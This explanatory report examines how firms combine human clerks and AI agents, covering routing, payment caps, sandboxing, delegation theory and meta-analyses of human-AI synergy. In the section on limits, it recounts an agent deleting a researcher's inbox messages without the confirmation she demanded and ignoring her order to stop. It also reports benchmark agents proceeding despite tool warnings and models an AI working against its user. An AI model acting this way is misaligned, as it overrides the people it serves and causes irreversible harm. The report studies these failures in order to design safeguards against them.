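### Why confidence can't settle who is right

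A firm without such records might simply follow whichever of the two is more confident, or average their estimates. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule of this kind is safe. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, such as whether an invoice is genuine or fraudulent.
- Each party gives a calibrated probability. Of all the invoices that the clerk rates as 75 per cent likely to be genuine, 75 per cent really are.
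- The aim is to get as many answers right as possible, and both kinds of mistake count equally.
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a decision, using no other information and no chance.
- The rule has to work for every possible pattern of cases.

Peng and colleagues require only that the rule do at least as well as the worse party. They prove that any rule that guarantees this must in effect always follow the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.

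This invented example of 18 invoices shows how a reasonable rule can fail. Each percentage is the estimated chance that an invoice is genuine.

| Number of invoices | Agent's estimate | Clerk's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% | Fraudulent |
| 6 | 75% | 100% | Genuine |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | Genuine |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | Fraudulent |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | Genuine |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | Genuine |

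Both parties are calibrated. For example, the agent gives eight invoices a 75 per cent chance of being genuine, and six of them are. Either party alone would get three invoices wrong, accepting two frauds and rejecting one genuine invoice. If the firm follows whoever is more confident, it accepts all 18 invoices and gets four wrong. Averaging the two estimates has the same result.

In the table, the invoice is fraudulent whenever one party estimates 75 per cent and the other 33, so a firm that had kept both sets of estimates together with the outcomes could get every invoice right. A firm can learn from calibration how reliable each party is on its own, but not how reliable the agent is when the clerk disagrees. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either data on how the two behave together, which learned deferral uses, or some independence between their errors, which a firm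 can't assume. The exception for certainty also suggests a cautious arrangement, in which one party decides and the other only corrects obvious mistakes.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that averaging will succeed, so averaging may still work well on the invoices a firm actually receives. The result also depends on the firm's aim. If the firm wanted accurate probabilities and judged them by their squared error, averaging could never do worse than the less accurate party. Few clerks are perfectly calibrated, so combinations in practice may face problems that the theorem doesn't cover.

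### Asking people only for what the model lacks

A firm can also divide the information that goes into a decision, as the car-parts chain did when it let merchants change only the sales forecast. It can narrow people's part further by asking them to estimate only the effect of information the software doesn't have.

Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), cited in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022), studied predictions of how long operations would take. They suggest giving the prediction program a person's adjustment instead of the person's own forecast. A surgeon might say that an operation will take 30 minutes longer because of something missing from the patient's record. A full forecast of 150 minutes would mix that fact with the surgeon's guess about everything the program had already taken into account.

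The program can then learn how much weight such adjustments deserve. If ε is the error in the software's forecast and η the person's change, one simple method is to add only a fraction β of each change. The fraction that minimises the variance of the remaining error is:

β = −cov(ε, η)/σ²(η)

With the variance and covariance from the car-parts experiment, β would have been 0.87, so the software should have accepted most of what the merchants proposed. If the merchants had been guessing, the covariance and β would have been close to zero, and the software would have ignored them. Using β in this way removes much of the danger that a person who knows something useful will add more noise than information.

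Chen and colleagues study a cruder method, in which a person sets a limit on the software's decision. In their example, software recommends a price of $5.10 for a gallon of fuel, but the station manager caps it at $5.00 because a station around the corner charges $4.80. They show mathematically that such a cap usually adds nothing if the software gets ever closer to the best price as it collects data. A cap can help if the software ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or has errors in its data. A manager with no evidence of any of these problems probably shouldn't override the software's price.

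### Advice that allows for being ignored

Where the software only advises, the person may not follow it, and the best decision may then be the wrong thing to recommend. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, represent this with an adherence level θ, the probability that a person follows the recommendation instead of doing what they usually do. If π_alg is the recommended policy and π_base the person's usual one, the policy that results is:

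π_eff = θ·π_alg + (1 − θ)·π_base

The software should then choose the advice that gives the best results for π_eff. This matters most when a good plan takes several steps. Suppose the purchasing manager usually places a normal order for valves, which earns €8,000. The software has found that a small order this week and a top-up next week would earn €10,000. But the manager would never order a top-up without advice, and if the manager places the small order and skips the top-up, the factory runs out of valves and the firm earns nothing.

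If the manager follows each recommendation with probability θ = 70 per cent, the small order is worth only €7,000 on average (0.7 × €10,000). The manager also ignores the first recommendation 30 per cent of the time, so recommending the plan earns the firm €7,300 on average (0.7 × €7,000 + 0.3 × €8,000), less than it would earn with no software. The software should recommend the normal order unless θ is above 80 per cent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from advice can make the results arbitrarily worse than either the software's plan or the old practice. They also find that the best advice changes only at certain values of θ, so a rough estimate of θ is often good enough.

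Alibaba has tried something similar in its warehouses, where software recommends a box for each order. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recount, the software did not account for goods that fold or compress, so workers sometimes chose smaller boxes than it recommended. Sun and colleagues (2022) changed the recommendation for orders where they expected workers to overrule it more than half the time. Workers then departed from the advice 19.3 per cent less, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

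The basic model assumes that people are equally likely to ignore good and bad advice. A manager who ignores advice mainly when it is wrong is more useful than the model predicts from θ, and software that gives this manager safer but less profitable advice could waste their ability to tell good advice from bad. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet offer an extension in which adherence varies with the situation, but the firm then has more to estimate.

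### Whether anyone can recognise the difficult cases

Routing works only if something identifies the invoices that the agent is likely to get wrong. The evidence suggests that agents are poor at detecting when they should stop, so the agent may not be reliable for this task, even though it has read the documents.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair consists of a task the agent should carry out and a version with one detail changed so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts gets no pair right, and one that guesses gets at most 25 per cent right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent, and the average was 45.7 per cent.

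Within each model, success at completing the task in one half of a pair had almost no connection with success at stopping in the other. The models did worst with conflicting evidence, where they got 28 per cent of pairs right on average. The valve invoice, which billed for 500 valves when 460 were delivered, is a problem of this kind. In some tasks, a warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning from one of its tools and went ahead anyway.

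The average model acted correctly in 81 per cent of the tasks where it should have acted, and correctly held back in 59 per cent of the others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the subsidiary's agent handed over 59 per cent of its unusual invoices and, needlessly, 19 per cent of its routine ones. By the formula above, the overall error rate would be about 4.3 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the agent alone. The firm would get less than a third of the possible gain, and the clerk would handle about 2,300 invoices a month instead of 1,000.

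Liu and colleagues submitted their study in May 2026, and newer models may do better. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at holding back. Asking an agent how sure it is may not solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues tested four models and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps they had taken.

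Supporters of routing can reply that the agent need not choose its own cases, since the firm could send every invoice from a new supplier to the clerk or train a separate router on past errors. Either way, the firm needs to know how the clerk and the agent would each have done on the same invoices, and ordinary records show only the decision of whoever handled each one. To find out, the firm would have to give some invoices to both, without showing the clerk the agent's answers. With the error rates in the example, about 100 unusual and 1,000 routine invoices would probably be enough to show who is better at each kind. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's model changed, and perhaps after the clerk had spent months handling only unusual cases.

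A router that has learned from past invoices can still miss a new kind of problem. If a fraudster copies the format, amount and timing of a regular supplier's bills, the fake invoice will look routine and go to the agent. The loss then depends on how much the agent can pay, and to whom.

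## The case for limiting what an agent is able to do

If a fake invoice looks exactly like a regular supplier's bill, the agent may accept it and a clerk may approve it. A payment system that pays only accounts already on file will still reject the payment to the fraudster's account. People who favour limits therefore put less effort into improving anyone's judgement and more into deciding what the agent can't do.

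In the review formula, a better agent lowers p, the chance of an error, and a more attentive reviewer raises d, the detection rate, but a firm may not know either number. A limit caps L, the size of the loss. If the payment system lets a refund agent pay at most $200 per customer and $10,000 a day, wrong refunds can't cost more than $10,000 a day, even if every refund is wrong and nobody checks them. The firm can calculate this maximum before the agent handles any cases.

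### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

The firm could instead tell the agent never to pay more than €5,000 without asking. The language model would choose its next step based on this instruction, the invoice, the emails and everything else it had read. It would usually comply, but nothing would force it to. If it complied 99.9 per cent of the time and received 1,000 invoices a month above €5,000, it would pay about one a month without asking. A limit in the payment system applies after the model has made its choice, so the system would reject a request to pay €5,001 whatever reasoning led to it.

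*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. If her mailbox had let the agent read messages but not delete them, its failure to follow the instruction would have done much less harm.

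Limits are most dependable when simple software can apply them. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies rules such as "never delete anything". It used a language model to work out which tools could delete, spend or send. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and stopped 4 per cent that it should have let through. Software can enforce a payment cap without this kind of judgement, but not a ban on sending confidential information. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and working environment, instead of relying only on permission prompts or safeguards in the model.

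### The limits a firm can set

Security specialists start with minimum necessary access, also called least privilege. The manufacturer's invoice agent has to read purchase orders, delivery records and the supplier file, and to submit payment orders. It doesn't need to edit suppliers' bank details, open the payroll or read the directors' email, so its login shouldn't allow any of these. This causes some inconvenience, because an agent that finds an outdated address has to ask someone to correct it.

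A cap per transaction limits the worst single mistake, and a cumulative cap limits the total over a day or a month. Cumulative caps are hard to set low enough. If the American subsidiary pays $1.5 million of invoices on a normal day, its daily cap has to be higher, perhaps $2 million, so a fault that affects every payment could still cause a large loss. The firm gains more from capping kinds of payment that are normally rare. For example, it might allow no more than $20,000 a day in total to accounts added in the past month. If a fault in those payments went unnoticed for five days, the loss could not exceed $100,000.

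The firm can also separate the power to propose a payment from the power to release it, as it does when two employees handle a large payment, and the second party can be software. For the valve invoice, the agent would submit a payment order, and a separate program would hold the bank login. That program would fetch the purchase order and the warehouse's count, multiply 460 valves by €40, and reject any payment above €18,400. Like an approval gate, it should take these records from the original systems, not from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar design for Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. In the web version, the agent never holds the password to the team's code repository. A separate program checks that each change is going to the permitted repository, then adds the password and sends the change on.

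A test environment is a copy of the firm's systems with no connection to real money or suppliers. A purchasing agent could work through last month's stock levels there, and staff could compare its orders with what the factory needed. They could also check whether the agent's limits work.

Some actions can't be reversed, but the firm can delay them. The payment system might hold any payment to a new account for 24 hours, and the pricing system might apply price changes overnight instead of at once. Deleted supplier records could go to an archive for 30 days. A delay doesn't prevent errors by itself, so a person or another program still has to review the pending actions before the time runs out.

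Finally, the firm can suspend the agent by withdrawing its logins, and it can have other software do this automatically. If the refund agent normally pays 100 refunds a day and has paid 200 by noon, the payment system could stop accepting its requests until a manager has investigated. The extra refunds might be legitimate, for instance because a faulty product has just gone on sale. Staff therefore need to be able to pay refunds by hand during the suspension, or managers will be reluctant to leave the automatic stop switched on.

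### Fewer questions inside a boundary

Limits can also reduce the number of approvals a firm needs. Claude Code used to need its users' approval before it changed a file or ran most commands, and people who see too many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic then added sandboxing, which runs the agent in a closed-off environment. The computer's operating system controls which folders the agent can change, and a separate program controls which internet servers it can contact. The agent works without approval inside those boundaries. If it tries to reach anything outside them, the user is notified immediately and can refuse.

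Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. A similar reduction in an accounts department would cut the number of clerks needed to approve the invoice agent's actions from 21 to three or four.

The figure comes from the company that sells the product, and it measures the number of prompts, not accidents. Writing code in a closed environment is also easier to contain than paying invoices, because a programmer can discard bad code before anyone uses it, while a payment has to leave the firm to work. Anthropic warns in its documentation that isolation reduces the harm from a breach but does not remove the risk.

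### The economics of restricted discretion

Every limit also stops some good decisions. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, usually with a manager or a public agency as the agent instead of software. The research starts with Bengt Holmström's work, including *On The Theory of Delegation* (Holmström, 1980). In this work, an agent knows something that its principal, the person or firm it acts for, does not, but the two want slightly different outcomes. The principal can't use payments to align their aims, so it chooses which decisions to permit and lets the agent pick among them.

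Suppose the right refund for a complaint is equally likely to be any sum from $0 to $100. The agent can work out the right sum but has a constant bias toward paying $10 too much. The firm measures its loss by the square of the error, so one $20 error is as bad as four $10 errors. With no limit, every refund is $10 too high and the expected loss is 10², or 100.

Now let the payment system cap refunds at c dollars. If the right refund is below c − 10, the agent still overpays by $10. If it is higher, the agent pays c. For caps between $10 and $100, the expected loss is:

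(c − 10) + [1,000 + (100 − c)³]/300

This is lowest when (100 − c)² = 100, which gives a cap of $90. At that cap, four in five refunds are still $10 too high. For the remaining fifth, the right sum is between $80 and $100, so the agent's $90 payment is wrong by at most $10, with an average squared error of about 33. The expected loss is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 33, or about 87.

Even the best cap removes only about 13 per cent of the loss, because most refunds are below it. A stricter cap can easily do harm. At $70, the expected loss would be about 153, since the firm would underpay many customers with large claims.

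Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, explain that in Holmström's version of the model, the more biased the agent is, the less freedom it should have. If the refund agent wanted to overpay by $40, the best cap on refunds would be $60. If it wanted to overpay by $50 or more, the firm would do best to pay everyone $50 and ignore what the agent knows. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out more generally when the firm should permit a single unbroken range of decisions, and show that it should if the agent's aims are close enough to the firm's.

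Anesi and Seidmann also show that permitting a single range is not always best when only a few answers can be right. Suppose the right refund is always nothing, half or all of a $100 purchase, and the firm permits only $0, $50 and $100. When the right refund is $50, an agent that would otherwise pay $60 pays $50, and the firm loses nothing. In this case, a short list of permitted amounts works far better than a cap.

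### What the firm has to know first

The $90 cap does nothing about an agent that pays $10 too little, because such an agent would never pay more than $90 anyway. A cap helps only if the firm knows that the agent tends to overpay. The firm would need a $10 floor to guard against underpayment, and it could set both limits if it didn't know whether the agent pays too much or too little. Laussel and Long (2019) similarly find that both a floor and a cap are best when voters don't know a politician's aims. A floor on refunds has a drawback, though, because a firm that pays at least $10 to everyone who complains will soon receive more complaints.

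The firm also has to know roughly how often each refund amount is right. If nobody ever deserves more than $70, the cap never takes effect. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, consider a principal that has no idea how often each case will arise and wants to minimize its worst-case loss. They prove that no fixed set of permitted decisions does better than complete freedom if the bias is at most half the range, or $50 in the refund example. Choosing the permitted set at random does better, but with a bias of $10 it lowers the worst-case loss only from 100 to about 99.99 by their formula, and customers would presumably object to refunds that depend on chance.

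Limiting many decisions together can achieve much more than limiting each one separately. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) gives the example of a supervisor who may divide a bonus pool of $150,000 among employees in any way. Because the total is fixed, the supervisor can't overpay everyone or underpay everyone, and so has good reason to divide the money fairly. Frankel proves that a fixed total gives the best guarantee against a constant bias, even if the firm doesn't know the bias's direction. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) finds that a ceiling on the average decision comes close to the ideal result when there are many independent decisions.

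In the refund example, suppose the agent sees 100 requests each morning and must pay out exactly $5,000. It can no longer add $10 to every refund, so it does best to raise or lower them all by the same small amount to make them total $5,000. The expected loss per refund falls from 100 to about 8.

This result holds only if the average right refund stays at $50 and the agent plans for the total, and a firm shouldn't take either for granted. If a faulty batch raises the average right refund to $70, the fixed total makes every refund $20 too low and the loss rises to 400. An agent that ignored the total would pay the first 83 or so customers $10 too much and leave nothing for the other 17, for an average loss of about 650, which is far worse than having no cap. A cumulative cap is therefore safer as an emergency limit well above normal spending than as a budget, unless the firm has tested how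 the agent behaves as the money runs out. Frankel adds that a budget works poorly with an agent that tends to treat everyone alike, or one that goes to extremes.

Similar reasoning applies to ordering stock. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) studies an organisation that buys through a division that is too willing to spend. They find that the division should have full flexibility below a spending cap. Under some further assumptions, the organisation only needs to set a maximum price for each quantity. The manufacturer could let a purchasing agent agree to any deal for valves that costs no more than €20,000 for 500 or €38,000 for 1,000.

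These models mostly assume a mild and steady bias. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI system that might be working directly against its user. In their medical example, a designer knows that 25 per cent of patients need a treatment and decides which facts about patients to give the AI. If the designer tells it only whether each patient has a characteristic found in 1 per cent of patients, the AI can cause wrong treatment for at most 1 per cent. Letting it influence more patients increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. A firm could likewise start a refund agent on a product line that brings in 1 per cent of complaints. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also supports narrow permissions. It shows that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even if the agent's aims differ moderately from the firm's, provided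 the agent is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable. Delegating every kind of problem requires almost perfect agreement between their aims.

### An experiment with rules that users write

All of this assumes that somebody chooses sensible limits. In August 2026 Yan tested whether ordinary users do. US residents who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a trip to the airport and travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's bank transactions.

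The experiment compared three arrangements:

- Under case-by-case approval, the participant allowed or denied every action.
- Under automated review, a language model had decided in advance which actions looked consistent with the tasks. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Under a user-written policy, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

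Yan registered the outcomes, the statistical models and the rules for excluding participants before collecting data. Of 121 people who finished, 113 met those rules.

| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | User-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
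| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but the policy group was smaller, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. The initial randomised sample gives the cleaner comparison, but only 16 of its 94 participants wrote policies. In that sample, user-written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 to 40 points. In the full sample, the adjusted gap was 20 points, with an interval from 8 to 32. The gap between policies and automated review was smaller and did not pass a stricter statistical check that Yan added later. Most of the necessary work got done in all three groups. Policies did not reliably save time over case-by-case approval once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them.

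Participants mostly avoided setting limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, people approved two-thirds of the overreach it proposed. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval and only 15 ran automatically. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants later approved 24 of those actions. People in all three groups still reported feeling well in control.

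It is unclear why people in the policy group approved so much more. They saw only the overreach that their own "ask" rules covered, so the 67 per cent can't be fairly compared with the other groups' figures. The arrangements also differed in several ways at once, and the study can't separate the effect of writing a rule from the effect of seeing fewer prompts. No real money or messages were at stake. The study also counted anything beyond the assigned tasks as "overreach", including actions people might welcome. All 31 policy users whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, as did more than 80 per cent of the others.

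### Who should write the limits

The experiment is weak evidence against limits, because most of the rules were "ask" rules, which are approval gates rather than limits. The "never" rules blocked all 31 cases of overreach that they covered, but they also blocked 11 necessary actions. The experiment does suggest that a company shouldn't expect untrained staff to set strict limits when the form they fill in offers a middle option that looks cautious.

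Supporters of limits can reply that specialists would do better, especially if they test their defaults before anyone uses them. On the scripted day, a default of "never" for private information would have blocked two of the seven cases of overreach for every participant without stopping any necessary action, yet only 10 of the 35 people in the policy group chose it. But "never" in all four categories would have blocked six of the eleven necessary actions along with all seven cases of overreach. Specialists would therefore need narrower rules, such as allowing the assistant to pay up to $40 for a ride that the user has requested. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules based on a user's repeated decisions, such as one allowing messages to someone the user has approved several times.

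None of the three groups used limits written by a specialist, so the reply remains a reasonable guess. Firms have advantages that Yan's participants lacked. A finance department can test a cap against records of past payments, and a bank that follows the OCC's suggestion will have stated an agent's permitted uses in checkable terms. But specialists also make mistakes, as Knight Capital's disconnected $2 million limit shows, and they may know less than a shop manager about which refunds are reasonable.

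A $90 cap will block the full refund for a customer who deserves $95, so someone has to be able to make an exception. If the clerk who handles the complaint can lift the cap whenever the agent asks, the cap becomes an approval gate again, with all the weaknesses of a hurried review. It would probably be safer for a different person to grant exceptions, one refund at a time, and for the payment system to restore the cap automatically after each one.

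## Whether people and AI decide better together than the better of them alone

A clerk who lifts a refund cap, approves a payment or takes over a difficult invoice adds their own judgement to the agent's. Researchers have run several hundred experiments on whether such combinations improve the result. On average, people do better with AI than without it. Far fewer experiments also test the AI alone, and in those the combination does worse on average than the better of the two alone.

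### Two comparisons and a common scale

Suppose the manufacturer tests 40 clerks on 100 old invoices whose correct treatment it knows. Twenty clerks work alone and get 80 right on average. The other twenty see the agent's answers and get 84 right. The agent alone gets 88. Seeing the agent's answers raised the clerks' score by four points, which is augmentation. There is no synergy, because the clerks who saw those answers still scored four points lower than the agent alone.

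To decide whether an agent is worth buying, a firm that must keep a person in the decision, perhaps because the law requires it, should compare clerks who have the agent's help with clerks who don't. A firm that already has the agent and is deciding whether to pay a clerk to check it should compare the clerk and agent together with the agent alone. A vendor can truthfully report that its agent makes clerks more accurate even if the agent is more accurate without them.

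Experiments measure performance in many ways, such as accuracy, speed or the quality of a text. To combine them, researchers convert each result to Hedges' g:

g = J·(M₁ − M₂)/s

M₁ and M₂ are the two average scores, s is the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups, and J is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. If the clerks' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, their four-point gain gives a g of about 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But g does not measure the gain in money, and it depends on how much scores vary within the groups. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, the same four-point gain would give a g of nearly 2.

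### The experiments up to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments gave more than one effect size because they tested several arrangements or used several measures. Every experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

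In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, the combination fell short by 0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, it came out 0.19 ahead. That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks and the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, however, so the manufacturer would have more reason to have a clerk and an agent write a complaint to the valve supplier together than judge the invoice together.

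It mattered even more who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that another team tested in the same way:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

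They suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. The clinicians' diagnoses discussed earlier under synergy also fit this pattern, since the combination beat both the clinicians and the AI only where the AI was weaker.

This result supports letting the agent decide and having people handle exceptions, and it counts against requiring human approval for every decision, at least as a way to reduce errors. As agents improve, they will probably overtake clerks at more tasks, and a routine human veto will then reduce accuracy more often. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as when an agent advises or proposes. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well supervision by exception works, or about giving different parts of a decision to people and AI. Only three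 experiments fixed in advance who would do which part. Their average gain was 0.22, but with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

### The October 2026 update

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the findings might not apply to agents that run on language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone. Following the researchers' preregistered plan, AI agents searched for studies, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The system reruns on a schedule to add new studies. By 26 October 2026 it had included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

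| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

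A g of 0.53 means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The intervals for the shortfall of 0.35 and the earlier 0.23 overlap, so it isn't clear that performance got worse. On average, generative AI has not done better, although the 2024 result for creation tasks had given some hope that it would.

The figure for synergy comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation. In nearly nine out of ten experiments, researchers didn't report how the AI did alone, which is what a firm with a working agent most needs to know. The 54 may also differ from the rest in other ways. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

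People and AI did better together when they divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of this kind. The new result is the most direct support so far for giving people and agents different parts of a decision, but it is weak evidence. The researchers examined many features of the experiments and did not correct for the number of tests. If ten features made no difference and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 27 per cent chance of at least one p-value of 0.031 or less. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in their tasks or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and want controlled experiments to test the idea.

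They also warn that the results vary greatly. About 94 per cent of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in the samples. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor forecast for any one accounts department, where people and AI together might do far better or far worse.

The automated method could have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, as what they call a sanity check, and had a model from a different developer recheck 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of the originals on titles and abstracts and 83 per cent on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring about the figures, but two models can make the same mistake in interpreting an experiment. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work in English. Peer review takes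 time, so many of the systems studied are probably older than those a firm can buy today.

### Whether participants had a chance to learn

In most of the experiments up to 2023, participants never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't learn from the results the way a new clerk learns which suppliers send careless invoices. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten gave such feedback in any of their conditions, and a typical study put people through one session of about 30 cases with no practice. Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 average therefore underestimates what people and AI could achieve together.

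Their reanalysis gives some support to this. Without feedback, the combination fell short of the better party by 0.17. With feedback, it came out 0.12 ahead, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper in experiments where the AI explained its answers:

| AI explained its answers | Combination compared with the better of the two | 95% credible interval | Effect sizes |
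|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One plausible reading is that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, and that people need to see results before they can tell good explanations from bad ones. This might also be why the 2024 analysis found no overall benefit from explanations.

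None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else may explain the difference. Only 24 effect sizes had both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues followed participants from case to case in three studies and found that people learned to go along with a better AI only when they had useful signals to learn from. This kind of learning reduces the loss, but someone who always follows the AI can at best equal it, and doing better also requires learning where the AI fails.

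Approval might work much better if clerks learn the outcome of their decisions, and so might any arrangement in which people choose when to rely on the agent. But many jobs offer as little feedback as the experiments did. A clerk who wrongly approves an overpayment may hear about it weeks later or never, and a lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The experiments with discouraging results may therefore be fairly realistic. The manufacturer could provide more feedback than they did by having someone work out the right answer for 20 invoices a day and tell the clerk the next morning.

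### Bankers, loan officers and stock

The savings-bank experiment, in which customers were more willing to follow joint advice, shows that a human veto can change a lot of advice without making it more accurate. Yang and colleagues had 27 experienced bankers judge ten personal loans each. The bankers recommended for or against investing, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, and could then change their minds. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70 per cent of cases and were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

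When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. A three-point loss from disagreements in 30 per cent of cases therefore means that the bankers were right in roughly 45 per cent of those disagreements, so their good corrections nearly offset their mistakes. With so few bankers, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two, so the result doesn't prove that their involvement was harmless.

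Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, ran a larger test with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each made 60 decisions on real past applications, ten for practice and ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. In one condition they had no help from AI. In another they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and in the other three they learned only whether this estimate was above a threshold.

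With the threshold at 50 per cent, the specialists were six percentage points more accurate than without AI and four points more accurate than with the exact estimate. The four-point gain closed 40 per cent of the gap to an ideal decision-maker, leaving them about six points short. The ideal in this experiment was to follow the AI, because nothing the specialists saw in an application improved on its prediction, so they could not have achieved synergy however carefully they worked. A firm in that position would make fewer errors by letting the software decide. If it must keep a person in charge, it can gain some accuracy by showing that person less detail than the exact estimate.

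Loan officers can add more when the software makes mistakes they can recognise. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gain came from a small number of cases in which its reasons seemed to contradict each other and the evaluators overruled it. Evaluators who could see those reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree. They mainly approved good borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Lu gives no figures in the interview, so the size of the gain is unclear, but the pattern favours dividing the work so that people supervise by exception rather than judge every case afresh.

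Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan records from a company that lends to small businesses. The company's loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when decisions relied more on soft information (facts that are hard to put in a database, such as an owner's reputation).

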